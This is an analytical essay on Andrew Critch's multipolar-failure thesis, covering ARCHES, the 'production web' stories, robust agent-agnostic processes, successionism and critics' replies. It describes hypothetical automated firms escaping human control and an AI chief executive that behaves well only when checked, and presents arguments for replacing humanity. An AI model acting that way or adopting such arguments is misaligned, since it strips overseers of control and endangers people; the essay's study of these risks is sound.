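# Andrew Critch on multipolar failure and competitive AI economies

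## How a machine economy could endanger humanity without a rogue AI

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a multipolar failure is a catastrophe that results from the combined behavior of many AI systems and the organizations that run them. A future is "multipolar" if several powerful actors or AI systems coexist and none controls the rest, and "unipolar" if one does. The more familiar worry about AI is a unipolar one, in which a single very capable system escapes its makers' control and seizes power. A multipolar failure may involve no such system and no one who could fairly be blamed.

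Andrew Critch thinks a multipolar failure is the more likely cause of human extinction. He is a mathematician and research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He has also run a company, Encultured AI, and worked as an algorithmic stock trader, according to *Dr Andrew Critch*, a biography on the website of SCAI, a Singapore AI conference. In a September 2020 podcast with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, he said the greatest danger comes from the externalities of competition among many AI systems and their owners. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke.

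He had laid the groundwork that spring in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, written with David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They asked how technical AI research could help prevent human extinction, and reviewed 29 lines of research with that aim.

Critch focuses on many systems partly because of a view about incentives, which Rohin Shah summarized in the Alignment Newsletter. On this view, companies have strong commercial reasons to make a product do what its buyer wants, so that problem will attract plenty of effort, but no one is clearly responsible for harms that emerge from many systems interacting. For example, a patient may get a huge medical bill because an authorization form went missing. The patient and the doctor's office can blame each other, and preventing the next such bill is nobody's job. In a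 comment on the newsletter, Krueger doubted that economic incentives would solve even the problem of one system and one user well enough, or soon enough.

### Delegation, alignment and prepotence

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as humans delegating tasks to AI systems. They label each case first by the number of human stakeholders, then by the number of AI systems. A person who asks one assistant to book a flight is an example of single/single delegation. A company that runs a fleet of warehouse robots is single/multi, since an institution with sufficiently unified aims can count as one stakeholder. If several governments share control of one system, the delegation is multi/single. A stock exchange where rival firms run trading programs is multi/multi, as is any economy with many AI systems.

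Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want, and it is hard to define when those people disagree. Critch and Krueger get around this by picking one outcome that nearly everybody wants to avoid, extinction. This sets a low bar, because a system that left humans alive but miserable would not count as misaligned in their sense.

The central concept in ARCHES is prepotent AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed that it should stop. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI that creates conditions in which humans cannot live. ARCHES also calls this misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI.

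An AI technology can be prepotent without being superintelligent, meaning far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger compare such a technology to a virus, which can kill a larger and smarter animal by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond. They suggest that an AI technology might become prepotent by replicating quickly, manipulating nations skillfully, or doing research and engineering better than all human experts combined.

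Two of their definitions let the concept apply to a whole economy. An "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete. And a technology that becomes prepotent years after people start using it counts as prepotent from that moment. Thousands of separately owned programs could therefore become prepotent together without anyone launching a dangerous machine.

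### Many copies and a fragile species

ARCHES contains two general arguments that support the economic scenario. The first, the multiplicity thesis, is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives to add more stakeholders and more systems. Outsiders will want a share of control because the system is so important. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never decided. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have a strong incentive to reproduce what they have seen.

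This makes a multipolar world likely but does not show that it would be dangerous. Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm in 1973. But competing trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. They decline to predict which example the future will resemble, and argue only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers.

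The second argument is that humans are more fragile than machines. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. A large change to the Earth that nobody can stop might push any one of these conditions out of range. Each way of dying out is unlikely, but there are many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten conditions matter and that an unguided change has a 90 percent chance of leaving each one within tolerable limits. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten stay within limits is only about 35 percent. Critch and Krueger conclude that prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable if nobody tried to make it safe.

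### From lost jobs to a lethal economy

Critch and Krueger combine these ideas in a scenario they call "type 2b" risk, the economic displacement of humans. It starts with ordinary automation, as AI systems gradually replace human workers until machines carry out most trade and even most consumption. They write that many people would find this bleak, but that it does not yet threaten human survival.

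Next, autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. The people who set up these companies might be idealists who want finance, manufacturing or supply chains to be more transparent or efficient. Later, autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Machine-run factories can then buy their raw materials from machine-run mines, so they no longer depend on human suppliers.

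Some combination of these companies may eventually be able to sustain and expand an economy with no human participation. Humans would then lose their leverage as trading partners, which comes from being able to refuse to deal with a business unless it offers them something. A business that doesn't need human workers or customers can ignore them. Critch and Krueger write that most people would have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species."

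At this point the machine economy could be prepotent, though no single company or government would have built it. Each participant acted for its own reasons, much as countries keep emitting carbon because each one gains locally from doing so. Nobody is in charge of the economy as a whole, including its safety. It consumes resources and emits waste, and by the fragility argument these side effects are hazardous to humans by default. Critch and Krueger write that the danger recedes if the leading autonomous corporations coordinate to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection for humans, for reasons other than what humans produce. Critch later developed this outline into more detailed stories about what he called a "production web."

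Critch and Krueger cite Alan Turing's 1951 Manchester lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, for the claim that a machine economy could become prepotent. In the passage they quote, Turing makes the broader prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. He was not describing trade or corporations there.

ARCHES moves too quickly from lost leverage to prepotence. People who can't bargain with a company may still be able to stop it. Even with nothing to sell, they might pass laws, confiscate property or cut off the electricity, and prepotence requires that all of this would fail even if everyone agreed to it. Elsewhere, ARCHES partly answers this objection by noting that switching a system off may be politically impossible once a society depends on it for something like food distribution. But if people refuse to order a shutdown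 because it would hurt, they are still able to order one. Even if nobody could stop a machine economy, humans might still be able to save themselves. Critch and Krueger place a category they call "extinctive" AI between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. It includes cases in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does, though they give it little attention. There is also dispute over whether governments and owners would in fact step in.

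### The proposed remedy

To avoid type 2b risk, Critch and Krueger call for ways of coordinating that would keep the economy dependent on humans and on AI systems aligned with humans. The last of their 29 research directions, on "human-compatible equilibria," addresses this most directly. There they look for economic and social roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a human with a machine.

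Their example of the problem is Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she lets such a firm choose her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets it write the headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Humans are liable to be replaced like this because they are slower than software or make worse decisions. A less obvious reason is that others can inspect a program's code and records, but a person cannot prove what she is thinking, so they may find the program easier to trust.

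The mathematics starts from a game in which two players each submit a computer program, and the programs' interaction determines each player's payoff. The programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. Critch and Krueger adapt this to a human H who deals with an AI system Q. They look for a program P that is in equilibrium with Q and also predicts very well how H would behave in P's place. If P exists, the relationship between H and Q should be reasonably stable. Critch had already proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other. The worry is that machines could use this ability to form a highly cooperative economy that leaves out humans, who have no code to show.

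All this is still a research question and has not yet produced a mechanism. A trivial solution is for the other party to pay out only to humans, but a competing firm would need a reason to adopt that rule. The authors also warn that the same theory could help people build AI systems that deal very stably with one another but badly with humans.

### An economy is not an arbitrary planet

The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from prepotence to extinction. Critch and Krueger support it by comparing an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But nobody generates an economy arbitrarily. People found companies to sell things to other people, and a company would lose business by killing its customers.

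Scott Alexander had worked through this objection in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. An algorithmic fund then buys the company, whose only customers are trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up like this. Some companies must sell to humans, others sell to those companies, and so on, and human shareholders ultimately own them all. A loop with no humans in it, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that trade only with each other, would have to form by accident.

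He did see one other way it could happen. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human buyer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the errors could add up to something no human wants. He could not say how much of an economy might go wrong this way, and he did not expect the scenario because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive first.

Critch and Krueger concede that the chance of surviving prepotent AI depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. They cite a theory that tightly coupled, complex systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, but also studies finding that some well-managed hazardous organizations run for decades without incident. They say the actual level of risk is beyond the scope of ARCHES.

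So the comparison with a random planet proves little about an economy. A more modest argument about side effects still holds without assuming randomness. The present economy exists to serve people, yet it alters the atmosphere because buyers do not pay for all the damage their purchases cause. People harmed by that damage can push back as workers, customers and voters. In the type 2b scenario, the damage continues while their power to do so shrinks. Whether that ends in extinction depends on how much purchasing power, property and political authority humans retain, and the fragility argument includes no estimate of these.

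### What Critch and Krueger leave open

Critch and Krueger state in *ARCHES* that their main goal is not to show that an AI catastrophe is likely, and that they are not ranking the 29 research directions. In 2020 they judged the AI systems then in use too limited to threaten human existence. On his web page about *ARCHES*, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement." In the podcast, however, he did rank the dangers, and he suggested that a researcher with no other preference should choose work on multiple stakeholders over work on making AI systems transparent.

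Critch and Krueger also leave out catastrophes short of extinction and futures in which humans survive but do not flourish. They take no position on what counts as a human, because they suspect the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to safety. For example, if no biological people remained but digital emulations of human minds went on working and trading, some would say that humanity had survived.

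## Critch's case: competition as the cause

A year after *ARCHES*, Critch (2021) turned its outline of a lethal economy into a set of short stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells the main story several times, changing who does what but keeping the ending. In an earlier post, he had urged safety researchers to study interactions among many AI systems and stakeholders, but had not described concretely how people might die out.

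### The production web

Story 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants," software that studies a company's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their teams directly and handle some conflicts between colleagues. Companies in nearly every industry automate layers of management, sometimes up to the chief executive, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors.

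The most automated companies can negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they begin to trade heavily with one another. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run with no input from companies outside it. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

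Life seems good at this stage, because the web sells people many very cheap goods. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the paper trail they need for an audit. Each company behaves roughly as if its goal were to maximize production, although its real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Suing the companies is hopeless, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers and these consumers are doing well.

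Eventually everyone realizes that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The companies no longer need to appease humans, and less and less of their activity benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

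In story 1b, coding assistants come first, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In story 1c, human institutions try to keep up. Some banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But other countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Strict countries then have to loosen theirs too or decline in importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

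The stories end the same way because the pressure to produce is the same in each. Story 1c is the most useful of the three because it gives a reason why governments might not step in, which *ARCHES* had left mostly open. The stories are also a partial reply to Scott Alexander, who thought a loop of companies with no humans in it would have to form by accident. In Critch's version, fast companies have a reason to prefer fast partners. He says much less about why the companies' human owners stop benefiting from them, and his critics focused on that gap.

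### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up.

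Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI system would not be enough to stop a harmful process, and that it could even be harder than changing the structure of society. Similarly, if you want to keep one member of a group away from a restaurant, it may be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade that one person to leave the group.

A robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Critch says competitive pressure plays this role in the production web. Faster producers take customers and resources from slower ones, including humans. If one company keeps its human managers, a rival takes its business and automation continues. An observer could therefore predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

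He then describes two ways to explain the extinction in these stories. On the agent-focused view, many agents destroyed humanity together, and none of them was the main cause. This suggests giving every agent a strong enough preference against marginalizing or killing humans. On the agent-agnostic view, competitive pressure created processes that first excluded humans from control and then drove them extinct. The remedy would be to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch regards these views as compatible, like chemistry and biology as descriptions of the body, and thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He concedes that nobody has yet worked out what level of competition would be "tolerable" in any given industry.

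RAAPs can be beneficial. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for markets in which organizations compete to provide AI regulation, because such a market could protect society regardless of which firms took part.

The concept is clear, but the stories are weak evidence that a real economy behaves this way. Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement illustrates robustness but doesn't test it. A test would need cases in which companies or countries resisted a competitive trend, and a record of how often competition pulled them back. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races "to the top" on safety as well as to the bottom.

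### Wars and economies at machine speed

Critch also tells stories in which events move faster and machines make more of the decisions. In the "flash war," two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with total annihilation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, so a false alarm has the same effect. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but Critch argues that the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause, whether a human or a machine gives the final order.

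The fast economic story, 1d, starts with a fictional company, CoinMart, that launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which here are automated businesses that find deals, broker them and take a cut. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, helped by anonymous news sites that leak true information to shift companies' bargaining positions. The DAOs win over the public with free solar-powered homes and free food. They also broker worldwide nuclear disarmament, sending lethal drones to pressure some leaders. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that each build more factories in about six hours. Humans then lose the same resources as in the slower stories.

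Critch takes no position on how quickly any of this could happen. He includes the fast versions partly because computer scientists can describe a mostly automated process in more exact technical terms.

### The assumption that firms are efficient

One reviewer, who has had everyone they mentored on alignment study the 2021 post, found some of its assumptions unconvincing. In nearly all the stories, a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change available. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, but thought more work on the scenarios could probably deal with most of these factors. Another commenter objected more fundamentally that the biggest dangers from AI do come from agents and that the post distracts from them.

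The production web can survive considerable inefficiency. It needs only enough automated suppliers in each essential industry, and a consumer boycott would do little to a mine that sells only to robot factories. Critch's claim of robustness is more vulnerable to the objection. If a protected monopoly or a state-owned utility can keep its human staff for decades without losing business, then competition isn't correcting the deviation, and it matters a great deal who runs the company. Critch's prediction that most workers would be gone "within a few years" also depends on firms adopting new tools quickly. The objection therefore leaves the web possible but makes it look less inevitable, and gives people more time to respond.

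### Industrial dehumanization

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) renamed the process "industrial dehumanization" and attributed it to a new cause. He defines it as the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, who then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. He divides industry into a "machine economy", which includes the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and a "human economy", which serves people but not machines and includes healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. He expects the machine economy to grow as the human economy declines.

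The new driver is what Critch calls successionism. A successionist foresees that AI will replace humanity within our lifetimes and accepts it. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from it until they die too. He lists six attitudes that can lead there:

- egoism or loyalty to one's own group
- shortsightedness
- hatred of humanity
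- willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, in which technology transforms or replaces the human body
- romantic love for an AI
- the belief that AI systems are humanity's children

This changes the argument, even though the two accounts share vocabulary. In Critch's 2021 account, the participants could all dislike where competition was taking them. By 2024 he was describing a process that is "effectively consensual" for a minority. This strengthens his case that obedient AI would not be enough, because an AI system could faithfully serve an owner who doesn't care whether humanity survives. But it also means that some people are to blame, and it makes the forecast depend on how many successionists there are and how much power they get.

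From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel okay about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Those conversations were not a survey, and his sample may be unrepresentative. His list also stretches his definition, because a shortsighted executive who never thinks about extinction has not accepted it. Such an executive is hard to distinguish from the ordinary competitors in the 2021 stories.

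More recent writers agree that such views exist in the industry, though without measuring how common they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes ideas favoring succession by AI as gradually gaining momentum. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "successionism" draws attention away from a larger group, who reject succession by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves, such as uploaded minds, to take over from biological humans.

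### The argument for replacing humanity

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, made a careful case for replacement years before Critch's post. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and that designers could leave out human failings such as aging, cruelty and insatiable desires.

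Shiller then argues from a principle about future generations. Most people agree that it is wrong to do great harm to future people for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by continuing to heat the planet for economic gain. The harm is wrong even though our choices affect which people will exist. Shiller sees no good reason to treat benefits differently, so he thinks we should greatly improve the lives of whoever comes next if we can do so by giving up comparatively little.

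Shiller expects that artificial creatures could eventually use limited resources, such as land, energy, raw materials and effort, to live much better lives than humans can. In that case, he argues, it would be good to let humanity end and give its resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial successors for company.

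Critch answers briefly that sacrificing humanity for a transhumanist future is "unnecessarily disloyal" and that people can develop AI without giving up their own existence. This does not address Shiller's argument that coexistence takes resources from better lives, since every acre that feeds a human could support one. Loyalty would not persuade Shiller either, because he regards attachment to our own species as understandable but without any weighty justification. Critch could make a stronger reply. Under Shiller's argument, living people must lose little and no one may impose extinction on them, so anyone who accepts it should oppose an economy that starves or poisons people.

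Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, shares more of Critch's worldview. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. His first premise was that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity. The others were that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Critch also starts from the lack of unified control, but treats it as a problem for people to solve. Sutton encouraged people to be proud of the transition, though he also wanted change to be voluntary.

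### Industries that care for people

Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it, and he would like humans to do something similar relative to machines. Companies that make money by keeping people healthy, fed and educated would have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. They would also need a large enough share of the gains from AI to keep pace with the machine economy. Critch supports laws that require human involvement in industry and social movements that celebrate humanity, but he thinks people concerned about AI neglect business.

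Healthcare is his first choice because it does immediate good and forces developers to work out how an AI system can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent. He also considers it less likely than most uses of AI to provoke international conflict. If China had much better hospitals, the United States would not be too alarmed, whereas better AI for education or entertainment might look like a tool for propaganda. He has a personal stake in this strategy as a cofounder of HealthcareAgents.com, which uses AI to help patients collect their records and research their conditions.

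One commenter asked how humans could sustain this kind of regulatory capture without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't. He wrote that humans must keep some power to survive, and that they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. Another commenter expected machine industries to grow so much faster that anything specific to humans would become tiny and easy to ignore.

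The plan is therefore a way to preserve power people already have, and would do little to restore it once they lose it. Hospitals have a reason to defend their patients only while someone can pay for treatment. If most people lose their wages, the money would have to come from savings, investments or the state, and Critch does not explain how healthcare companies would protect those sources.

### The odds in 2021 and 2024

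In the discussion after the 2021 post, Critch put the chance of a multi-party race to extinction this century at 10 percent or more. He meant a scenario in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology, and over the safety of its economic activities, until humans die out involuntarily. He put the chance of a unipolar world takeover at about 3 percent at most. He did not condition either figure on AI reaching a particular level or on humanity surviving some earlier danger. He said both had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing the risks more openly and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

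By 2024 he was far more pessimistic. He gave an 80 percent chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all human work, before the end of 2029. He then divided an 85 percent chance of extinction into two parts:

- **Loss of control, 35 percent.** Humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. Most of this probability, 28 points, falls before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
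- **Industrial dehumanization, 50 percent.** Humanity gets through the arrival of AGI but then gradually cedes control of the Earth. Here 40 of the points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

The 50 percent is a share of all outcomes. Critch explained that it excludes every case in which a loss of control comes first, even if a machine economy then causes the deaths. He gave humanity a 65 percent chance of avoiding a loss of control, so his figures imply about a 77 percent chance (50 divided by 65) that industrial dehumanization would kill the survivors. He presented his estimates as a forecast he hoped people would change.

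Critch's earlier and later estimates cover different things, so we can't conclude that his estimate of multipolar extinction rose exactly fivefold. The 10 percent was a minimum and covered involuntary extinction, while the 2024 process has willing participants. Losing control of an early AGI system is also a broader category than a takeover by a single power. Still, different definitions alone can hardly explain such a large change. Critch offers no calculation for either set of numbers, so they reflect his judgment after long thought about the problem and add no independent support to his argument.

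### Extinction without intent

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, classify ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intent lay with states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. The competitive economy belongs under "unintentional omnicide," the category for cases where no one intended to kill. A war of automated drone fleets, much like the flash war, goes under states because someone meant to kill at least some people.

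Their story of unintentional omnicide removes the political recourse that humans partly retained in the production web. Robots become friends and coworkers, and they gain legal rights in more and more places. AI systems advise politicians and later hold office themselves. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers, as well as most of the electorate. When solar panels become more profitable than crops, humans have neither the money to buy food nor the votes to protect farmland, and most of the remaining population starves or dies from other side effects of the machine economy. People could lose both political and economic power in this way, but only after a series of decisions to grant machines rights, which voters could refuse to do.

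Successionists do not all fit into one category. Those who accept extinction as a side effect of progress could take part in an unintentional omnicide, while those who set out to kill everyone to give AI a "fresh start" belong in the category for individuals. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so their taxonomy does not cover the peaceful ending that Shiller recommends. They assign no probabilities to their five categories and propose no solutions, because most solutions involve a political choice about who should have the power to prevent omnicide.

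## Would well-aligned AI systems prevent the failure?

In the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, three researchers objected that Critch's stories describe ordinary misalignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, wrote that the management assistants and automated businesses in the stories do not pursue the goals of their own users and owners. Paul Christiano, who had worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, asked when a firm that served its shareholders would use its resources against them. He argued that such a firm would also automate everything and trade with other automated firms, but the proceeds would still go to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, agreed that good alignment between each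 system and its user "basically blocks the scenarios."

The objection is awkward for Critch because he expects companies to work hard on making AI do what its buyers want. Christiano could not see how to reconcile that expectation with a story in which shareholders lose everything to systems they bought.

Another commenter pointed out that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting the people who hold them. An investor may own stock in a company that poisons the town where she lives. This gap should narrow as the harm grows, because she might accept some pollution for a higher share price but would not agree to suffocate for it.

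### Boards that stop checking

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and the board's input keeps it aligned. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is one obstacle.

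A game with two companies shows the structure. The payoffs here are illustrative, and company A's comes first in each pair.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A therefore drops its check-ins whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the result is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have agreed on. Both AI systems may have obeyed their boards throughout, so Critch is right that obedience to each board does not guarantee a good result for all of them. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good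 at bargaining.

But nobody dies in this game. A payoff of 2 is worse than 3, but the owners may still collect a comfortable profit. If everyone would instead die when both companies drop their check-ins, we could score that outcome as -100 for each. A board that expects its rival to drop its check-ins would then do better to keep its own, because it would get 1 instead of -100. Boards that understood the danger would no longer have the same reason to race.

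With many companies, each can still have an incentive to race even when the outcome is terrible. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and each one that drops check-ins gains 1 point but costs every company, including itself, 0.01 points. Each company gains 0.99 points by dropping them, whatever the others do. If they all do it, each ends up 9 points worse off than if none had. Critch called his scenario a tragedy of the commons, and this version fits that description better than the two-player game does, though it still doesn't explain why the owners lose their proceeds.

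The boards would also deal with each other more than once. If each can see what the other did, the threat of dropping check-ins in return may be enough to make both keep an agreement. In the game with two companies, a board that breaks the agreement gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. A board therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least one half. This somewhat supports Critch's call for transparency research, because the threat only works if a company can tell what its rival's AI is allowed to do.

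Christiano objected mainly to the AI chief executive. He was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought this system had very little of it. In his view, an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, and knows that its other actions will kill its owner, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. One commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how hard the check-ins are. On this account, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training it.

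### A million small errors

Critch defended treating alignment as a matter of degree by pointing out that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10^-44. He concluded that it is unsafe to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect.

This calculation assumes that errors multiply. They might multiply if, for example, each AI system designs its successor and passes on only 99.99 percent of what its own makers wanted. But they would not multiply if a million separate systems each served a different customer, because the average customer would still get 99.99 percent of what they wanted.

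The arithmetic also assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. If people restore the chain to full alignment every 100 steps, it never falls below about 99 percent. If they wait 10,000 steps, it falls to about 37 percent before each repair. So the arithmetic is a good argument for keeping check-ins, but it does not show that almost-aligned systems must end in disaster. Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to perfect alignment might converge on it. He doubted that this would work from very far away, and thought it would depend partly on how other parties bargained.

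### Could AI negotiate the missing agreement?

If boards cannot reach an agreement, their AI systems might reach one for them. Kosoy argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves if they saw a small chance that their peers would do the same. Another commenter wondered why an automated chief executive wouldn't go to its board, explain where the race was heading, and propose a deal that it could then take to other companies.

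Critch answered that companies will bargain well over simple goals, such as production, and badly over complex ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for an example. He pointed out that an American widget maker that gave away its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business. If it sold them instead, it would be doing what its American owners wanted. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But their human owners would gain too. His example does not explain why the same negotiators would fail to agree on keeping their owners alive, which is also a simple goal and one that nearly all owners share.

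Another commenter tried to make Critch's idea more precise with an example. Suppose two AI systems are mostly aligned, each giving 90 percent weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources. They have learned strategies that neither would gain by changing alone, and these lead them to fight over resources until the Earth is uninhabitable. The commenter doubted that this would happen with very capable systems, since a system that bargains badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

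Timing may be a bigger problem for Kosoy's proposal. AI good enough to design these agreements would have to arrive before boards had handed over too much control, and people would have to ask for its help. An automated chief executive could warn its board without waiting for a check-in, since asking for speed doesn't mean asking to be kept uninformed. But the board could ignore the warning, as Critch imagines. Kosoy said only that cooperation could plausibly be reduced to the problem of aligning one system with one user, and she wanted more research on it.

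### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman thought governments would force an agreement if companies did not. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including themselves.

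This would turn a problem involving thousands of companies into one involving a handful of governments. Shulman thought these governments were few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept a large economic cost while staying ahead of smaller countries. He expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, than like climate change. He said this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, but probably wouldn't.

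Critch worried that no single step would be alarming enough to make leaders act. He imagined two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A comes to care more about efficiency, and its automated companies help A pull ahead. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders have little power over the group, so B lets a similar group grow. The AI systems are aligned with the people who use them, but those people are not committed to human survival. This scenario anticipates Critch's later account of successionism. It is also his best answer to Shulman, because honest advice is of little use to leaders who have lost power or no longer care. But a competent adviser should be able to forecast a slow decline as well as a sudden disaster, so the early leaders would have to ignore many warnings.

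Another commenter offered a version of Critch's flash war in which the AI advisers are honest but wrong. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but not very good at dealing with an enemy. The systems openly recommend automatic retaliation to their leaders, believing that it is safe. When a crisis comes, the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

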